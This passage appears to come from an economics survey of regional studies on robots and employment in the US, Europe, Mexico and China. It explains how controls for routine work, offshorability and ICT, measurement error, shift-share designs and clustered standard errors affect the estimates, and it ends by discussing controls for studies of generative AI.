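Suppose firms can offshore 30 per cent of tasks and robots can do 20 per cent. Before robots arrive, home workers do 70 per cent and foreign workers do 30 per cent.

| Overlap between robot tasks and offshorable tasks (ξ) | Home workers | Foreign workers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Half (0.5) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
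| Complete (1) | 70% | 10% | 20% |

With complete overlap, robots displace only foreign workers, and home workers benefit from cheaper production without losing any tasks. With no overlap, robots displace only home workers, who may also have to pay more for imported inputs because robots lower their wages relative to foreign wages.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues then tested which case fits the United States between 1990 and 2015. They measured automation by imports of industrial robots, a reasonable proxy because Japan and Germany together earn half of the world's robot revenue. They used tables of which industries use which imports to assign robots to 66 industries, compared with 19 in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. Their instrument was the growth of robot imports in eleven European countries.

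Robot imports reduced manufacturing employment, but by less in zones whose industries did more offshoring. They also reduced offshoring, both in industries and in zones. Bonfiglioli and colleagues sorted occupations by Autor and Dorn's offshorability index and by a separate index of whether robots could replace the worker. Job losses were concentrated in occupations that robots could replace and that firms could not easily offshore. This is consistent with robots taking over some work that firms would otherwise have done abroad, though this did not fully offset the job losses at home.

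An ordinary control for offshorability misses this effect, because it shifts a zone's predicted employment by the same amount however many robots the zone has. A researcher can allow for it by adding the product of the two measures:

ΔY_c = a + β × Exposure_c + γ × OFF_c + θ × (Exposure_c × OFF_c) + controls + e_c

The effect of one more robot is then β + θ × OFF_c. In an invented example where β is −0.5, θ is 0.2 and offshorability is in standard deviations from the mean, one more robot would lower the employment rate by 0.5 percentage points in the average zone, 0.3 points in a zone one standard deviation above the average, and 0.7 points in a zone one standard deviation below. A regression without the product term would give an estimate near −0.5 for all three zones.

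The evidence for the effect is mixed. Bonfiglioli and colleagues cite research that finds little return of production from abroad, and Stapleton and Webb's study of Spanish firms found that robots increased imports overall. The two US studies also differ on wages, with Acemoglu and Restrepo finding clear falls and Bonfiglioli and colleagues finding increases that were not always significant. The offshoring variables may not explain this difference, because the later study also covers a longer period, including the Great Recession, and measures robots differently.

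## Robot studies in Europe and other regions

Outside the United States, economists have mostly measured robot exposure as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, by combining each industry's robot adoption with local employment shares. Their controls for other technologies vary more. Of the four European studies compared here, only one includes RTI and offshorability, while the other three control for trade and investment in information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers and telecommunications equipment.

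### Average RTI and offshorability in six EU countries

Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), in *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages*, studied 116 regions in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden between 1995 and 2007. They divided each region's population into 18 groups by sex, age and education, and regressed the change in each group's employment rate on the region's robot exposure.

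They averaged Goos and colleagues' scores for the two occupation indices over each region's jobs. They describe the offshorability score as based on recorded offshoring events, but Goos and colleagues based it on ratings by Blinder and Krueger's coders and used the events only as a check.

The table shows the robot coefficient as controls were added one at a time. The coefficient is the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for one more robot per thousand workers. Standard errors are in brackets.

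| Control added | Robot coefficient | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.45 (0.39) | 1,382 |
| Dummy for Finland, France, Germany and Sweden | −0.31 (0.10) | 1,382 |
| Population, age and education | −0.16 (0.05) | 1,308 |
| Manufacturing share | −0.16 (0.05) | 1,292 |
| RTI, offshorability, Chinese and US imports | −0.27 (0.09) | 1,129 |
| Growth of ICT capital | −0.26 (0.07) | 1,129 |

In Chiacchio and colleagues' study, the estimated harm from robots grows by two-thirds when the two indices are added, whereas a similar step barely changed the result in Acemoglu and Restrepo's US study. But Chiacchio and colleagues added import exposure at the same time, and missing data removed 13 per cent of the observations. Robots may have done little harm in the regions that dropped out. Rerunning the previous regression on the remaining 1,129 observations would separate the effect of the controls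 from that of the smaller sample.

Adding ICT capital to the regression with robots alone cut the robot coefficient from −0.45 to −0.12, but adding it after the demographic and industry controls changed the coefficient very little. Those controls evidently already accounted for most of the variation that ICT capital shares with robots.

Their preferred estimates, −0.16 and −0.20, use instruments for robot exposure. At an employment rate of 48 per cent, there are about 2,080 people for every thousand workers, so these estimates imply a loss of 3.3 to 4.2 jobs per robot. The instruments combine robot adoption in Britain and Denmark with the strictness of each country's employment protection law. Using these laws is a weakness because they can affect employment directly. The estimate of −0.20 is very imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −1.04 to −0.02.

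### ICT investment as the control in Germany, France and Italy

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records to follow employment in 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. They controlled for demographics, the employment shares of nine broad industry groups, growth in net exports to China and Eastern Europe, and growth in ICT equipment per worker, but not for RTI or offshorability.

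Without the trade and ICT controls, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 0.05 per cent fewer jobs. The estimate was −0.08 per cent with trade added and +0.07 per cent with ICT added as well. All three estimates are close to zero and have standard errors of 0.14 or more, so the change of sign does not alter the conclusion.

Adding ICT raised the robot coefficient by 0.147, and each extra euro of ICT equipment per worker was associated with 0.0245 per cent fewer jobs. By the omitted-variable formula, dividing the first number by the second implies that a county with one more robot per thousand workers had about €6 more ICT equipment per worker. This is small compared with the average increase in ICT equipment of about €660, so the link between the two technologies was weak.

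The ICT control matters more for manufacturing jobs, which fell by 0.62 per cent per robot with trade controlled and by 0.47 per cent with ICT controlled too. Dauth and colleagues calculated standard errors that allow for the tendency of regions with similar industries to experience similar shocks. With these, the first estimate is 2.0 standard errors from zero and the second only 1.6. With conventional standard errors, the second is still clearly significant, at 2.9. Whether the ICT control weakens the evidence for factory job losses therefore depends on the choice of standard errors.

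The near-zero total combines a loss of 1.7 manufacturing jobs per robot with a gain of 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly in business services. Dauth and colleagues split the employment outcome into routine and non-routine jobs, classing an occupation as routine if its share of routine tasks was above the 66th percentile. Each robot was associated with a loss of 2.3 routine manufacturing jobs and a statistically insignificant gain of 0.6 non-routine ones.

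ICT had the opposite sign in the six-country study, where employment grew faster in regions with faster growth in ICT capital. Both teams assigned national ICT figures to regions based on each region's industries, so the variable partly reflects a region's industry mix. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of IT capital, it also combines computers that replace clerks with computers that help other staff.

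In a chapter of Ing and Grossman's *Robots and AI* (2023), Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel report estimates for 297 French employment zones. Without controls, one more robot per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014 was associated with a 1.32-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio. Adding ICT and trade exposure reduced the estimated fall to 1.01 points, which was still clearly significant.

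With only the manufacturing share as a control, the estimate fell to −0.39 (0.25), which is not distinguishable from zero. Other combinations of industry and regional controls gave significant estimates between −0.69 and −0.99. As with light manufacturing in the United States, the industry controls affected the result more than the technology controls did.

Dottori's *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020) covers Italian local labour markets from the early 1990s to 2016 and finds no harm to total employment. Manufacturing employment fell where robot exposure was higher, but the statistical evidence for this became weak or disappeared after Dottori controlled for trade and ICT.

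*What workers and robots do* (Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues, 2025), a newer Italian study, groups jobs by physical activity rather than by routine content. It matched the functions of robots to the activities of occupations between 2011 and 2018. Where robot adoption grew more, the share of robot operators rose and the share of workers who rely heavily on their torso fell. This grouping suits research on robots better than RTI does, because RTI does not distinguish an assembler from a filing clerk.

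### Countries that receive offshored work

In Mexico, offshorable work is a reason that jobs arrive, and foreign robots can take those jobs away. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied this in 1,805 Mexican commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. Many of the jobs at risk were in maquiladoras, factories that assemble imported parts for export and pay no tariffs on the parts. Faber measured each zone's exposure to US robots as:

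Foreign exposure_c = Σ_i f_ci × (ΔR_i × O_i ÷ F_i)

Here f_ci is the share of zone c's workers in maquiladoras in industry i in 1990, and F_i is the industry's maquiladora employment in thousands. ΔR_i is the increase in US robots in the industry, and O_i is imports from Mexico as a share of the industry's US output. Suppose American carmakers add 10,000 robots and imports from Mexico equal 2 per cent of US car output. Then 200 of those robots count as competing with Mexican workers. With 50,000 workers in Mexican car maquiladoras, this is 4 robots per thousand workers. A zone with a tenth of its workers in these plants has an exposure of 0.4.

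Offshoring is therefore part of the robot measure, not a separate control. To account for other technology, Faber controlled for each zone's routine share in 1990, using Autor and Dorn's US scores. Adding this share, Chinese import competition and the tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) together changed the estimate for US robots from −0.75 to −0.58 points of employment per decade. Both estimates are significant, so the conclusion holds, but the change cannot be attributed to the routine share alone.

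The average exposure was 0.30, which implies about 270,000 fewer Mexican jobs over the 25 years. The effect appears after 2000, when the estimate is −0.66, compared with −0.02 in the 1990s. Adding the same three controls changed the estimate for robots installed in Mexico itself from −0.07 to 0.30, but neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler studied Mexico from 2004 to 2014 in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019). They estimate that one more US robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase in that decade, would lower the growth of Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. They found no effect on total wage employment.

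In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) combined RTI with exposure to imported robots, using a household survey that followed the same people from 2014 to 2022. They adjusted RTI for how the tasks in an occupation vary with the level of development. Workers in more routine occupations had lower incomes, while those in provinces more exposed to robots had higher incomes, so one measure could not replace the other.

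Niño Zarazúa and Wang attribute the gain to higher productivity, but provinces may also have bought more robots because they were growing fast. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) also used Chinese household data, but found that a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure cut employment by 7 per cent and hourly earnings by 8 per cent. If regional growth is the cause, controlling for routine work would not settle this disagreement.

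### The designs side by side

The table covers the studies that estimated the effect of robots on employment with and without technology and trade controls. Each coefficient is the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

| Study | Regions and years | Controls added | Outcome | Without them | With them | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiacchio and colleagues | 116 EU regions, 1995–2007 | Average RTI and offshorability, imports | Employment rate, points | −0.16 | −0.27 | No, though the sample shrank |
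| Dauth and colleagues | 402 German counties, 1994–2014 | Net exports, ICT equipment | All jobs, per cent | −0.05 | +0.07 | No |
| Dauth and colleagues | The same | The same | Manufacturing jobs, per cent | −0.59 | −0.47 | Less certain |
| Aghion and colleagues | 297 French zones, 1994–2014 | ICT and trade exposure | Employment ratio, points | −1.32 | −1.01 | No |
| Dottori | Italian local labour markets, early 1990s–2016 | Trade, ICT | Manufacturing jobs | Negative | Negative, with weak or no significance | Yes |
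| Faber | 1,805 Mexican zones, 1990–2015 | Routine share, Chinese imports, NAFTA tariffs | Employment ratio, points per decade | −0.75 (US robots) | −0.58 | No |

### Why the estimates differ

Aghion and colleagues put the French loss at ten jobs per robot, compared with three to four in the six EU countries and about none in Germany. Labour institutions probably explain part of the gap. In Germany, existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their original employer where robot exposure was higher, often in a new job at the same plant. Firms instead created fewer factory jobs for young people, who went into services. Dauth and colleagues also found that manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. But French law also protects permanent employees strongly, so institutions cannot be the whole explanation.

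The effects of robots also depend on which industries use them. In Germany, robots in the car industry and in other industries reduced manufacturing employment by similar amounts, but only those in the car industry increased service jobs. German carmakers export heavily, so cheaper production could raise their sales and their spending on local services. In France, the car, rubber and food industries use 74 per cent of robots. Controlling for the local shares of those three industries raised the standard error of the French estimate to 0.80, too large to support any conclusion.

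The base year determines which jobs count as exposed. The European studies use industry shares from the mid-1990s, when the average region in the six-country study already had 1.6 robots per thousand workers. Those shares may therefore already reflect early automation, a problem that Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided by using shares from 1970. In Mexico, Faber used the industries of 1990, whereas Artuc and co-authors used employment from 2000 and exports from 2004. US robots may already have changed where export work was located by the time of the later data, which could partly explain their different findings on jobs.

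The regions in the six-country study are also large, averaging 2.2 million people. A large region is more likely to contain both factories that cut jobs and service firms that add them, which should make the net loss look smaller. Dauth and colleagues tested this by merging their 402 counties into 258 and then 141 larger areas. The pattern of factory losses and service gains remained, but the estimates became less precise. Region size is therefore unlikely to explain the German result, although larger regions make it harder to separate the effects of robots from those of computing when a study has few regions.

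Scores borrowed from US occupations make the controls weaker. Dauth and colleagues could classify routine jobs from a 1991 survey of German workers, but no routine scores existed for the occupation codes in the Mexican census. Faber therefore used US scores, combining US occupations into broader groups to match the Mexican codes and giving each occupation in a group equal weight, regardless of how many people worked in it. The resulting errors leave some of the effect of computing in the robot estimate, so the small change in that estimate after adding the routine share is less reassuring in Mexico than in the United States.

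## How the controls can mislead and how to detect it

If the estimated effect of robots barely changes when a researcher adds a control, the control may simply be a poor measure of its subject. A routine employment share from the wrong year can absorb part of the effect of robots, and standard errors calculated as if distant car-making towns were independent can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Most of these problems show up in the published tables or in a simple extra regression.

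### Noisy controls

Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, work out how much bias remains when a researcher controls for an imperfect measure. Let Y be the change in employment, R robot exposure and X the true confounder, such as exposure to office software:

Y = βR + γX + e

X = δR + u

The researcher observes only a proxy, X + m, where m is random error. Leaving X out biases the robot coefficient by γδ, as in the omitted-variable formula. Adding the proxy leaves a bias of γδθ, where

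θ = σ²_m ÷ (σ²_u + σ²_m)

Here σ²_m is the variance of the error and σ²_u is the variance of the part of X that robot exposure does not predict. If R and X both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, then δ = ρ and σ²_u = 1 − ρ². The proxy's reliability λ is the share of its variance that is true variation, so σ²_m = (1 − λ) ÷ λ. Substituting these gives

Remaining bias = γρ(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λρ²)

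The table uses γ = −1 and ρ = 0.5, and assumes that the true effect of robots is −0.40.

| Control in the regression | Remaining bias | Robot coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Proxy with reliability 0.2 | −0.42 | −0.82 |
| Proxy with reliability 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| Proxy with reliability 0.8 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Perfect measure | 0 | −0.40 |

A proxy that is half noise removes less than half of the bias. If its reliability is 0.2, adding it moves the estimate only from −0.90 to −0.82. Many readers would call that stable, although the estimate is still twice the true effect.

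The relevant reliability is that of the variation left in the measure after the other controls are included. It can be much lower than the raw measure's reliability because the controls absorb true differences between zones but not random error.

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how unreliable a proxy would have to be to overturn a result. In the 2017 working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, adding the routine share moved the robot coefficient from −0.775 to −0.751. Because robots and the routine share were only weakly correlated, the control removed a fraction of the bias roughly equal to its reliability. If the reliability was 0.5, a perfect measure would have moved the coefficient by about 0.05. If it was 0.1, a perfect measure would have moved it by about 0.24, to −0.54. For office computing to explain the whole coefficient, the reliability would have to be about 0.03,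 which is hard to believe of a measure that predicted where firms adopted computers.

This calculation assumes random error. A proxy can also be incomplete, as when a routine share built from clerical ratings captures office work but misses routine factory work. Controlling for it then does not remove the bias from the missing part, even if it measures the rest accurately. Researchers can correct for random error by using a second measure with unrelated errors as an instrument for the first. If the proxy is incomplete, they need another control for the part it misses.

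### Putting the control on the left-hand side

Pei and colleagues recommend a balancing test, in which the researcher regresses the proxy on robot exposure and the other controls instead of adding it to the employment regression. Random error in the outcome, here the proxy, makes the estimate less precise but does not shrink it towards zero. In the example above, the slope is 0.5 on average whether the proxy's reliability is 1 or 0.2.

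Pei and colleagues compared how often the two tests detect a real confounder in a sample of 100 observations. When noise made up 85 per cent of the proxy's variation after allowing for the treatment, the balancing test was almost certain to detect a strong link between treatment and confounder, but the test that compares coefficients never detected a link more than 65 per cent of the time. In simulations with that much noise and no link, the coefficient comparison falsely detected one barely 1 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent, so it was too cautious in small samples.

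Researchers rarely test formally whether the two coefficients differ and tend to judge by eye. Relying on the two standard errors is misleading because both estimates come from the same data, so their errors are correlated. A change that is small relative to either standard error can still be statistically significant.

The balancing test shows whether robots and the control are correlated, but not whether the control affects employment. When several controls are accurately measured and all related to the treatment, comparing the treatment coefficient with and without them can be a more powerful test. A study should therefore report both.

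Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones with high and low exposure to robots and found significant differences in only three characteristics: the share of workers in manufacturing, the share in light manufacturing, and women's share of manufacturing jobs. The routine share did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than the stability of the coefficient that office computing did not distort their estimate.

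An imprecise balancing estimate can be insignificant even when a relevant link exists. Suppose the confidence interval extends to 0.5 points more routine work for each extra robot per thousand workers. Multiplying by −0.187, the routine share's coefficient in the working paper, gives a possible bias of about −0.09. Reporting this figure is more informative than reporting only that the estimate is insignificant.

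### Controls measured after the robots arrive

If robots eliminate routine jobs, zones with more robots will have lower routine shares by the end of the study period. Controlling for the routine share at that point compares zones with equal shares, which removes some of the effect being studied. Economists call such a variable a post-treatment control, or a bad control.

In the invented example below, all four zones start with a routine share of 33 per cent. Each robot per thousand workers lowers that share by one percentage point, and office software lowers it by two points in zones B and D. Each robot per thousand workers also directly lowers employment by 0.3 points, and each point of routine share lost lowers it by another 0.2 points.

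| Zone | Robots per thousand workers | Routine share at the end | Change in employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 31 | −0.4 |
| C | 2 | 31 | −1.0 |
| D | 2 | 29 | −1.4 |

Employment fell by an average of 1.2 points in the two zones with robots and 0.2 points in the two without, so the full effect is −0.5 per robot. A regression that controls for the routine share at the end compares zones B and C, which both have 31 per cent. It gives −0.3 because it leaves out the jobs that disappeared when robots took over routine work. Controlling for the share at the start, which is the same in every zone, gives the correct −0.5.

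The error can also go the other way. Suppose zones start with different routine shares, each extra point of initial share lowers employment by 0.2 points through software, and each robot still lowers the share by one point. If two zones finish with equal shares, the one with an extra robot must have started with a share one point higher. The robot coefficient then includes the software losses from that point and is −0.7 instead of −0.5.

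One sign of this problem is a control measured after robots began to spread. Another is a robot coefficient that changes when the researcher replaces an early routine share with a later one. The remedy is to measure the share in a year before robots spread. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. A share from 1990 is therefore nearly free of the problem, but by 2000 about 30 per cent of the increase over the whole period had already happened.

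Controls for changes during the study period carry the same risk. As a robustness check, Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for changes in each zone's demographic make-up between 1990 and 2007. Some of their estimates suggest that robots caused people to move away, an effect about a quarter as large as the fall in employment, so robots may have caused part of the demographic change. The robot estimates stayed similar, but a large change would have been difficult to interpret.

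### Rival causes and channels

Even a control measured at the right date may not belong in the regression. A study of robots should control for rival causes that would have reduced employment even without robots, as accounting software did in insurance offices. But if the control captures a channel through which robots themselves reduce employment, such as the disappearance of welding jobs, including it removes part of the effect being studied.

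In the working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged that firms might adopt digital or monitoring technologies because they had bought robots. They suggested reading their estimates, in that case, as the combined effect of robots and the changes that robots triggered. A regression that controls for those technologies estimates the narrower effect of robots alone. Both effects are reasonable to study, but a study should make clear which one it estimates.

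The routine share overlaps with robot exposure because it counts assemblers, whose work robots can do, as well as clerks, whose work software can do. A 1990 share cannot result from robots installed later, but it can still predict where they went. Robot exposure, like any industry average, misses differences within an industry. Suppose a carmaker has its head office in one zone and its assembly plant in another. Both zones have a measured exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, but the assembly zone actually gets 3 and the head-office zone gets 1.

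| | Assembly zone | Head-office zone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exposure | 2 | 2 |
| Actual robots | 3 | 1 |
| Routine share in 1990 | 36 | 32 |
| Change in employment at −0.4 per robot | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Predicted exposure cannot explain the 0.8-point gap between the two zones, so the regression attributes it to the routine share, with a coefficient of −0.2 per point. A reader could mistake this for the effect of computers, although robots caused the whole gap. If zones with higher predicted exposure also tend to have more routine factory work, the robot coefficient shrinks too, because the regression attributes some of the jobs lost to robots to the routine share. Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrument cannot correct this, since their measure of American robot adoption is also predicted from industry shares.

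If the routine share predicts job losses among men in production jobs, and not mainly among women and clerical workers, it may be capturing some of the effect of robots. Researchers can address this by splitting the share into office and factory work, controlling for routine office work in the main regression and adding routine factory work only as a check. If the robot coefficient shrinks only when the factory share is added, this suggests that the factory share and robot exposure overlap, though the factory share can also reflect other changes in manufacturing.

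An index of which jobs robots can do would overlap even more. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that industries' robot adoption closely follows a replaceability index by Graetz and Michaels, which measures the share of an industry's occupations that involve tasks robots can perform. Controlling for such an index would compare zones with equal scope for robots, discarding much of the variation that identifies the effect of robots.

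### Reading two correlated indices

The routine share and average offshorability are so strongly correlated across US zones that a regression with both estimates their combined effect more precisely than the effect of either one, a problem called collinearity.

Suppose the coefficient on each index would have a standard error of 0.10 if the two indices were uncorrelated. Their correlation of 0.66 raises each standard error to 0.13. If both coefficients are −0.20, each is 1.5 standard errors from zero and not significant. But the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in both indices is −0.40, with a standard error of 0.11, which is significant. The difference between the two coefficients has a standard error of 0.24, so the regression provides little evidence about which index matters more.

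Random measurement error also distorts the comparison. Suppose true exposures to offshoring and to computing have a correlation of 0.66, and only offshoring affects employment, with γ = −1. If the offshorability index has a reliability of 0.5 and the routine share is accurate, the formula for a noisy proxy, with the routine share in place of robots, gives a coefficient of −0.42 on the routine share, although its true effect is zero. This is another reason to be cautious about regressions in which offshorability loses its effect once routine work is added, since the better-measured index tends to pick up part of the other's effect.

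The usual signs of collinearity between the two indices are coefficients that are individually insignificant but jointly significant, and a coefficient that changes sign when the other index is dropped. Researchers can check for these signs by reporting regressions with each index alone and with both, along with a joint significance test.

None of this justifies dropping one of the indices from a robot study, because the standard error on the robot coefficient depends on how well all the controls together predict robot exposure. Dropping offshorability because its coefficient is insignificant gains little precision and may bring back the bias it was included to remove.

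### What a shift-share measure requires

Robot exposure combines national changes by industry, called shifts, with local employment shares. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to justify such a measure.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift developed the approach that relies on the shares. It assumes that zones with many and few workers in an industry would have followed the same employment path without robots. This must hold for each industry, especially those with the most weight in the estimate. An industry's Rotemberg weight is larger when its robot growth was larger and when its local share better predicts robot adoption. The researcher calculates these weights, then checks whether the shares with the highest weights predict earlier employment changes or other characteristics of the zones. In the US study, the car industry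 has so much weight that the assumption mainly concerns car towns.

The alternative, which Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel set out in earlier work, relies on the shifts. If a lottery covering many industries decided which ones got better robots, car towns might still differ from other towns in many ways, but towns with such differences would on average get typical exposure. The approach therefore needs many independent shifts but no assumption about the shares.

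Counting industries overstates how many there are if a few of them dominate. The effective number of shifts is

1 ÷ Σ s_i²

where s_i is industry i's average share of employment across zones. In an invented economy with 19 equally large industries, the answer is 19. If one service industry employs 60 per cent of workers and the other 18 divide the rest equally, it is 2.7.

Borusyak and colleagues consider the first approach implausible for robot studies because industry shares are "generic". A zone's share of car workers measures its exposure to robots, but also to foreign competition, fuel prices and anything else that affects carmakers. The second approach is also difficult because the robot data cover only 19 industries. A robot study's credibility therefore depends heavily on specific evidence that nothing else happened to the main robot-using industries at the same time.

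With so few industries, even a check on the shifts themselves is weak. A correlation among 19 industries has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and among the 13 manufacturing industries about 0.55, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's correlation of −0.41 between robots and offshorability within manufacturing could be chance or a real link. By contrast, Borusyak and colleagues could check hundreds of industries in the study of Chinese imports, and found the import shifts unrelated to earlier wages, skill levels and computer investment.

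### Controls at the level of the shock

If an influence varies by industry, the control should too. Suppose researchers worry that robots spread faster in industries with much routine work. Borusyak and colleagues recommend averaging the industry characteristic with the same local shares that the exposure measure uses:

Control_c = Σ_i ℓ_ci × q_i

where ℓ_ci is industry i's share of employment in zone c and q_i is the industry's routine share nationally. A zone with 10 per cent of its workers in cars, 20 per cent in insurance and 70 per cent in farming, with routine shares of 45, 60 and 5 per cent, would score 4.5 + 12 + 3.5 = 20 per cent.

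A routine share calculated from the zone's own occupations addresses a separate problem, which is that zones with unusually routine jobs may have had different prospects whatever their industries. A study can include both controls. The local share alone does not fully control for a link between robots and routine work across industries.

The control should also use shares from the same year as the exposure measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo built robot exposure from 1970 employment shares but controlled for 1990 manufacturing shares. The guide's rule implies controlling for 1970 manufacturing shares instead, because otherwise the exposure measure can still reflect differences in how industrial the zones were in 1970. In the study of Chinese imports, Borusyak and colleagues found smaller effects, especially on total employment, when they controlled for the manufacturing share from the matching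 year, separately for each period.

One of Acemoglu and Restrepo's checks controls for each zone's exposure to industries that were already shrinking. They calculated this exposure by multiplying each industry's national employment decline between 1970 and 1990 by its local share in 1970. Adding this variable changed the employment coefficient from −0.448 to −0.411, so earlier industrial decline explains little of the result.

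### Standard errors when regions share industries

Lansing in Michigan and Wilmington in Delaware are both among the ten US zones most exposed to robots. A fall in car sales would probably hurt both. Standard errors clustered by state allow for correlated errors among zones in Michigan but treat Lansing and Wilmington as unrelated. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed that regions with similar industries are likely to have correlated errors wherever they are, and that the usual methods then find significant effects far too often. Their standard errors allow for this correlation, as long as the shifts are independent of each other or fall into known independent groups. Borusyak and colleagues get a similar correction by running an equivalent regression with industries as the observations.

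*On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (Ferman, 2026) tests several methods on Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. The test keeps each zone's employment outcome and industry shares, replaces the real robot growth of the 19 industries with random numbers, and reruns the regression many times. The random numbers have no effect on employment, so a reliable method should find a significant effect in about 5 per cent of the runs.

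| Outcome kept fixed | Significant results with standard errors clustered by state |
|---|---|
| Main outcome as observed | 33.0% |
| Main outcome with the estimated robot effect removed | 25.6% |
| Outcome from before the robots | 5.9% |
| The same, with the estimated placebo effect removed | 4.9% |

The 33 per cent figure overstates the problem, because the observed outcome still contains the effect of real robots, and zones with similar industries share that effect. Ferman suggests that the gap between the later and earlier outcomes may arise because the effect of robots differs between industries. If so, clustering by state would be adequate for testing whether robots had any effect, but not for calculating the margin of error around the average effect.

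However, the reassuring figures for the earlier outcome are weak evidence. In further simulations with the robot data, Ferman introduced enough correlation between similar zones that the usual test rejected a true hypothesis 15 per cent of the time. The two versions of the check detected the problem in only about 60 and 46 per cent of cases.

The corrected standard errors are not a safe alternative in this setting. They worked well in the study of Chinese imports, with 395 industries, but produced large distortions in the robot study and in a Brazilian trade study with 20 industries, with false positives in up to 54.7 per cent of runs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found little difference between their original and corrected standard errors, but with 19 industries that agreement is only mildly reassuring.

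If the errors are roughly normal, a false-positive rate of 25.6 per cent means that the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.7. Ferman used regressions without population weights, for which Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate is −0.516 with a standard error of 0.118. Multiplying that standard error by 1.7 puts the estimate about 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 4.4, so there is still evidence that robots reduced employment, but it is much weaker. Ferman also mentions randomisation inference, which compares the real estimate with those from simulated shifts. It can work with few industries, but only if the assumed process that assigns robots to industries is credible.

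### A checklist for a published study

The questions below apply to any regional robot study that uses these controls. The last column gives the answers for the US study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Problems with dates, dominant industries or standard errors can overturn a conclusion. Collinearity matters mainly when a study draws conclusions from the coefficients on the indices.

| Question | Warning sign | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
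|---|---|---|
| Which kind of routine work does the control measure? | The study only says "routine share" | The Autor and Dorn share, which suits offices better than factories |
| Did the researchers regress the controls on robot exposure? | The only evidence is a stable coefficient | Yes, and three industry variables differed |
| What year does each control describe? | A year after robots had spread, or a change during the study | 1990 for the routine share |
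| Could robots have caused the control, or could it stand in for them? | No estimate without the control | Estimates with and without it |
| Does the study include both indices? | The authors dropped one because it was insignificant | Offshorability only in a separate check |
| Do industry controls use the same shares as robot exposure? | Shares from different years | Matching for industry trends, not for manufacturing |
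| How many industries are there, and does one dominate? | No breakdown by industry | 19, with most of the weight on cars |
| Do the standard errors allow for similar industries in distant regions? | Clustering by area only, and no placebo test | Both kinds reported, but neither is reliable with 19 industries |

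## Choosing controls when the technology studied is AI or a newer robot

RTI and offshorability suit a study of factory robots because they mostly measure exposure to other changes that happened at the same time. They fit generative AI less well, because software such as ChatGPT can sort and record information like older software but can also draft contracts and write computer programs, work that nobody has reduced to explicit rules. Language models can do much of the work of both a filing clerk, who has a high RTI, and a programmer, who has a low one.

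In a study of generative AI, RTI measures exposure to an older trend that could also explain changes in employment. Software had been replacing clerks for decades before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If clerical jobs were shrinking by 2 per cent a year and programming jobs were growing by 2 per cent, an AI-exposed group made up of 60 per cent clerks and 40 per cent programmers would shrink by 0.4 per cent a year without any AI. If the shares were reversed, the group would grow by 0.4 per cent. Leaving out RTI can therefore bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction.

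Offshorability poses a different problem, because much the same features that let a worker abroad do a desk job also let a language model do it. A control for offshorable desk work may therefore absorb part of the effect of AI, while omitting it may lead a study to attribute to AI job losses caused by offshoring.

### Scores built for one technology

Instead of using RTI, some economists score occupations by their exposure to a particular machine. Graetz and Michaels built their replaceability index by marking the US occupations whose titles matched an entry in a list of uses for industrial robots, such as welding, painting and assembling. An industry's score is the share of its 1980 hours worked by people in the marked occupations.

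The economist Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from patent titles, with verbs such as "inspect" and "weld", and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores high for robots if its tasks resemble what robot patents describe. Webb scored software and AI separately in the same way, so a researcher can study one technology and control for the others. But patents describe the technology of their time, so the robot score mostly reflects programmed machines for repetitive factory work.

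Ability-based scores, which Felten, Raj and Seamans developed for AI, start from the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation, such as manual dexterity and written comprehension. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied the method to current robotics research. They drew up 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over uneven ground, and had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each ability. An occupation's score before standardisation is:

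Robotics exposure_o = Σ_a (R_a × w_oa) ÷ Σ_a w_oa

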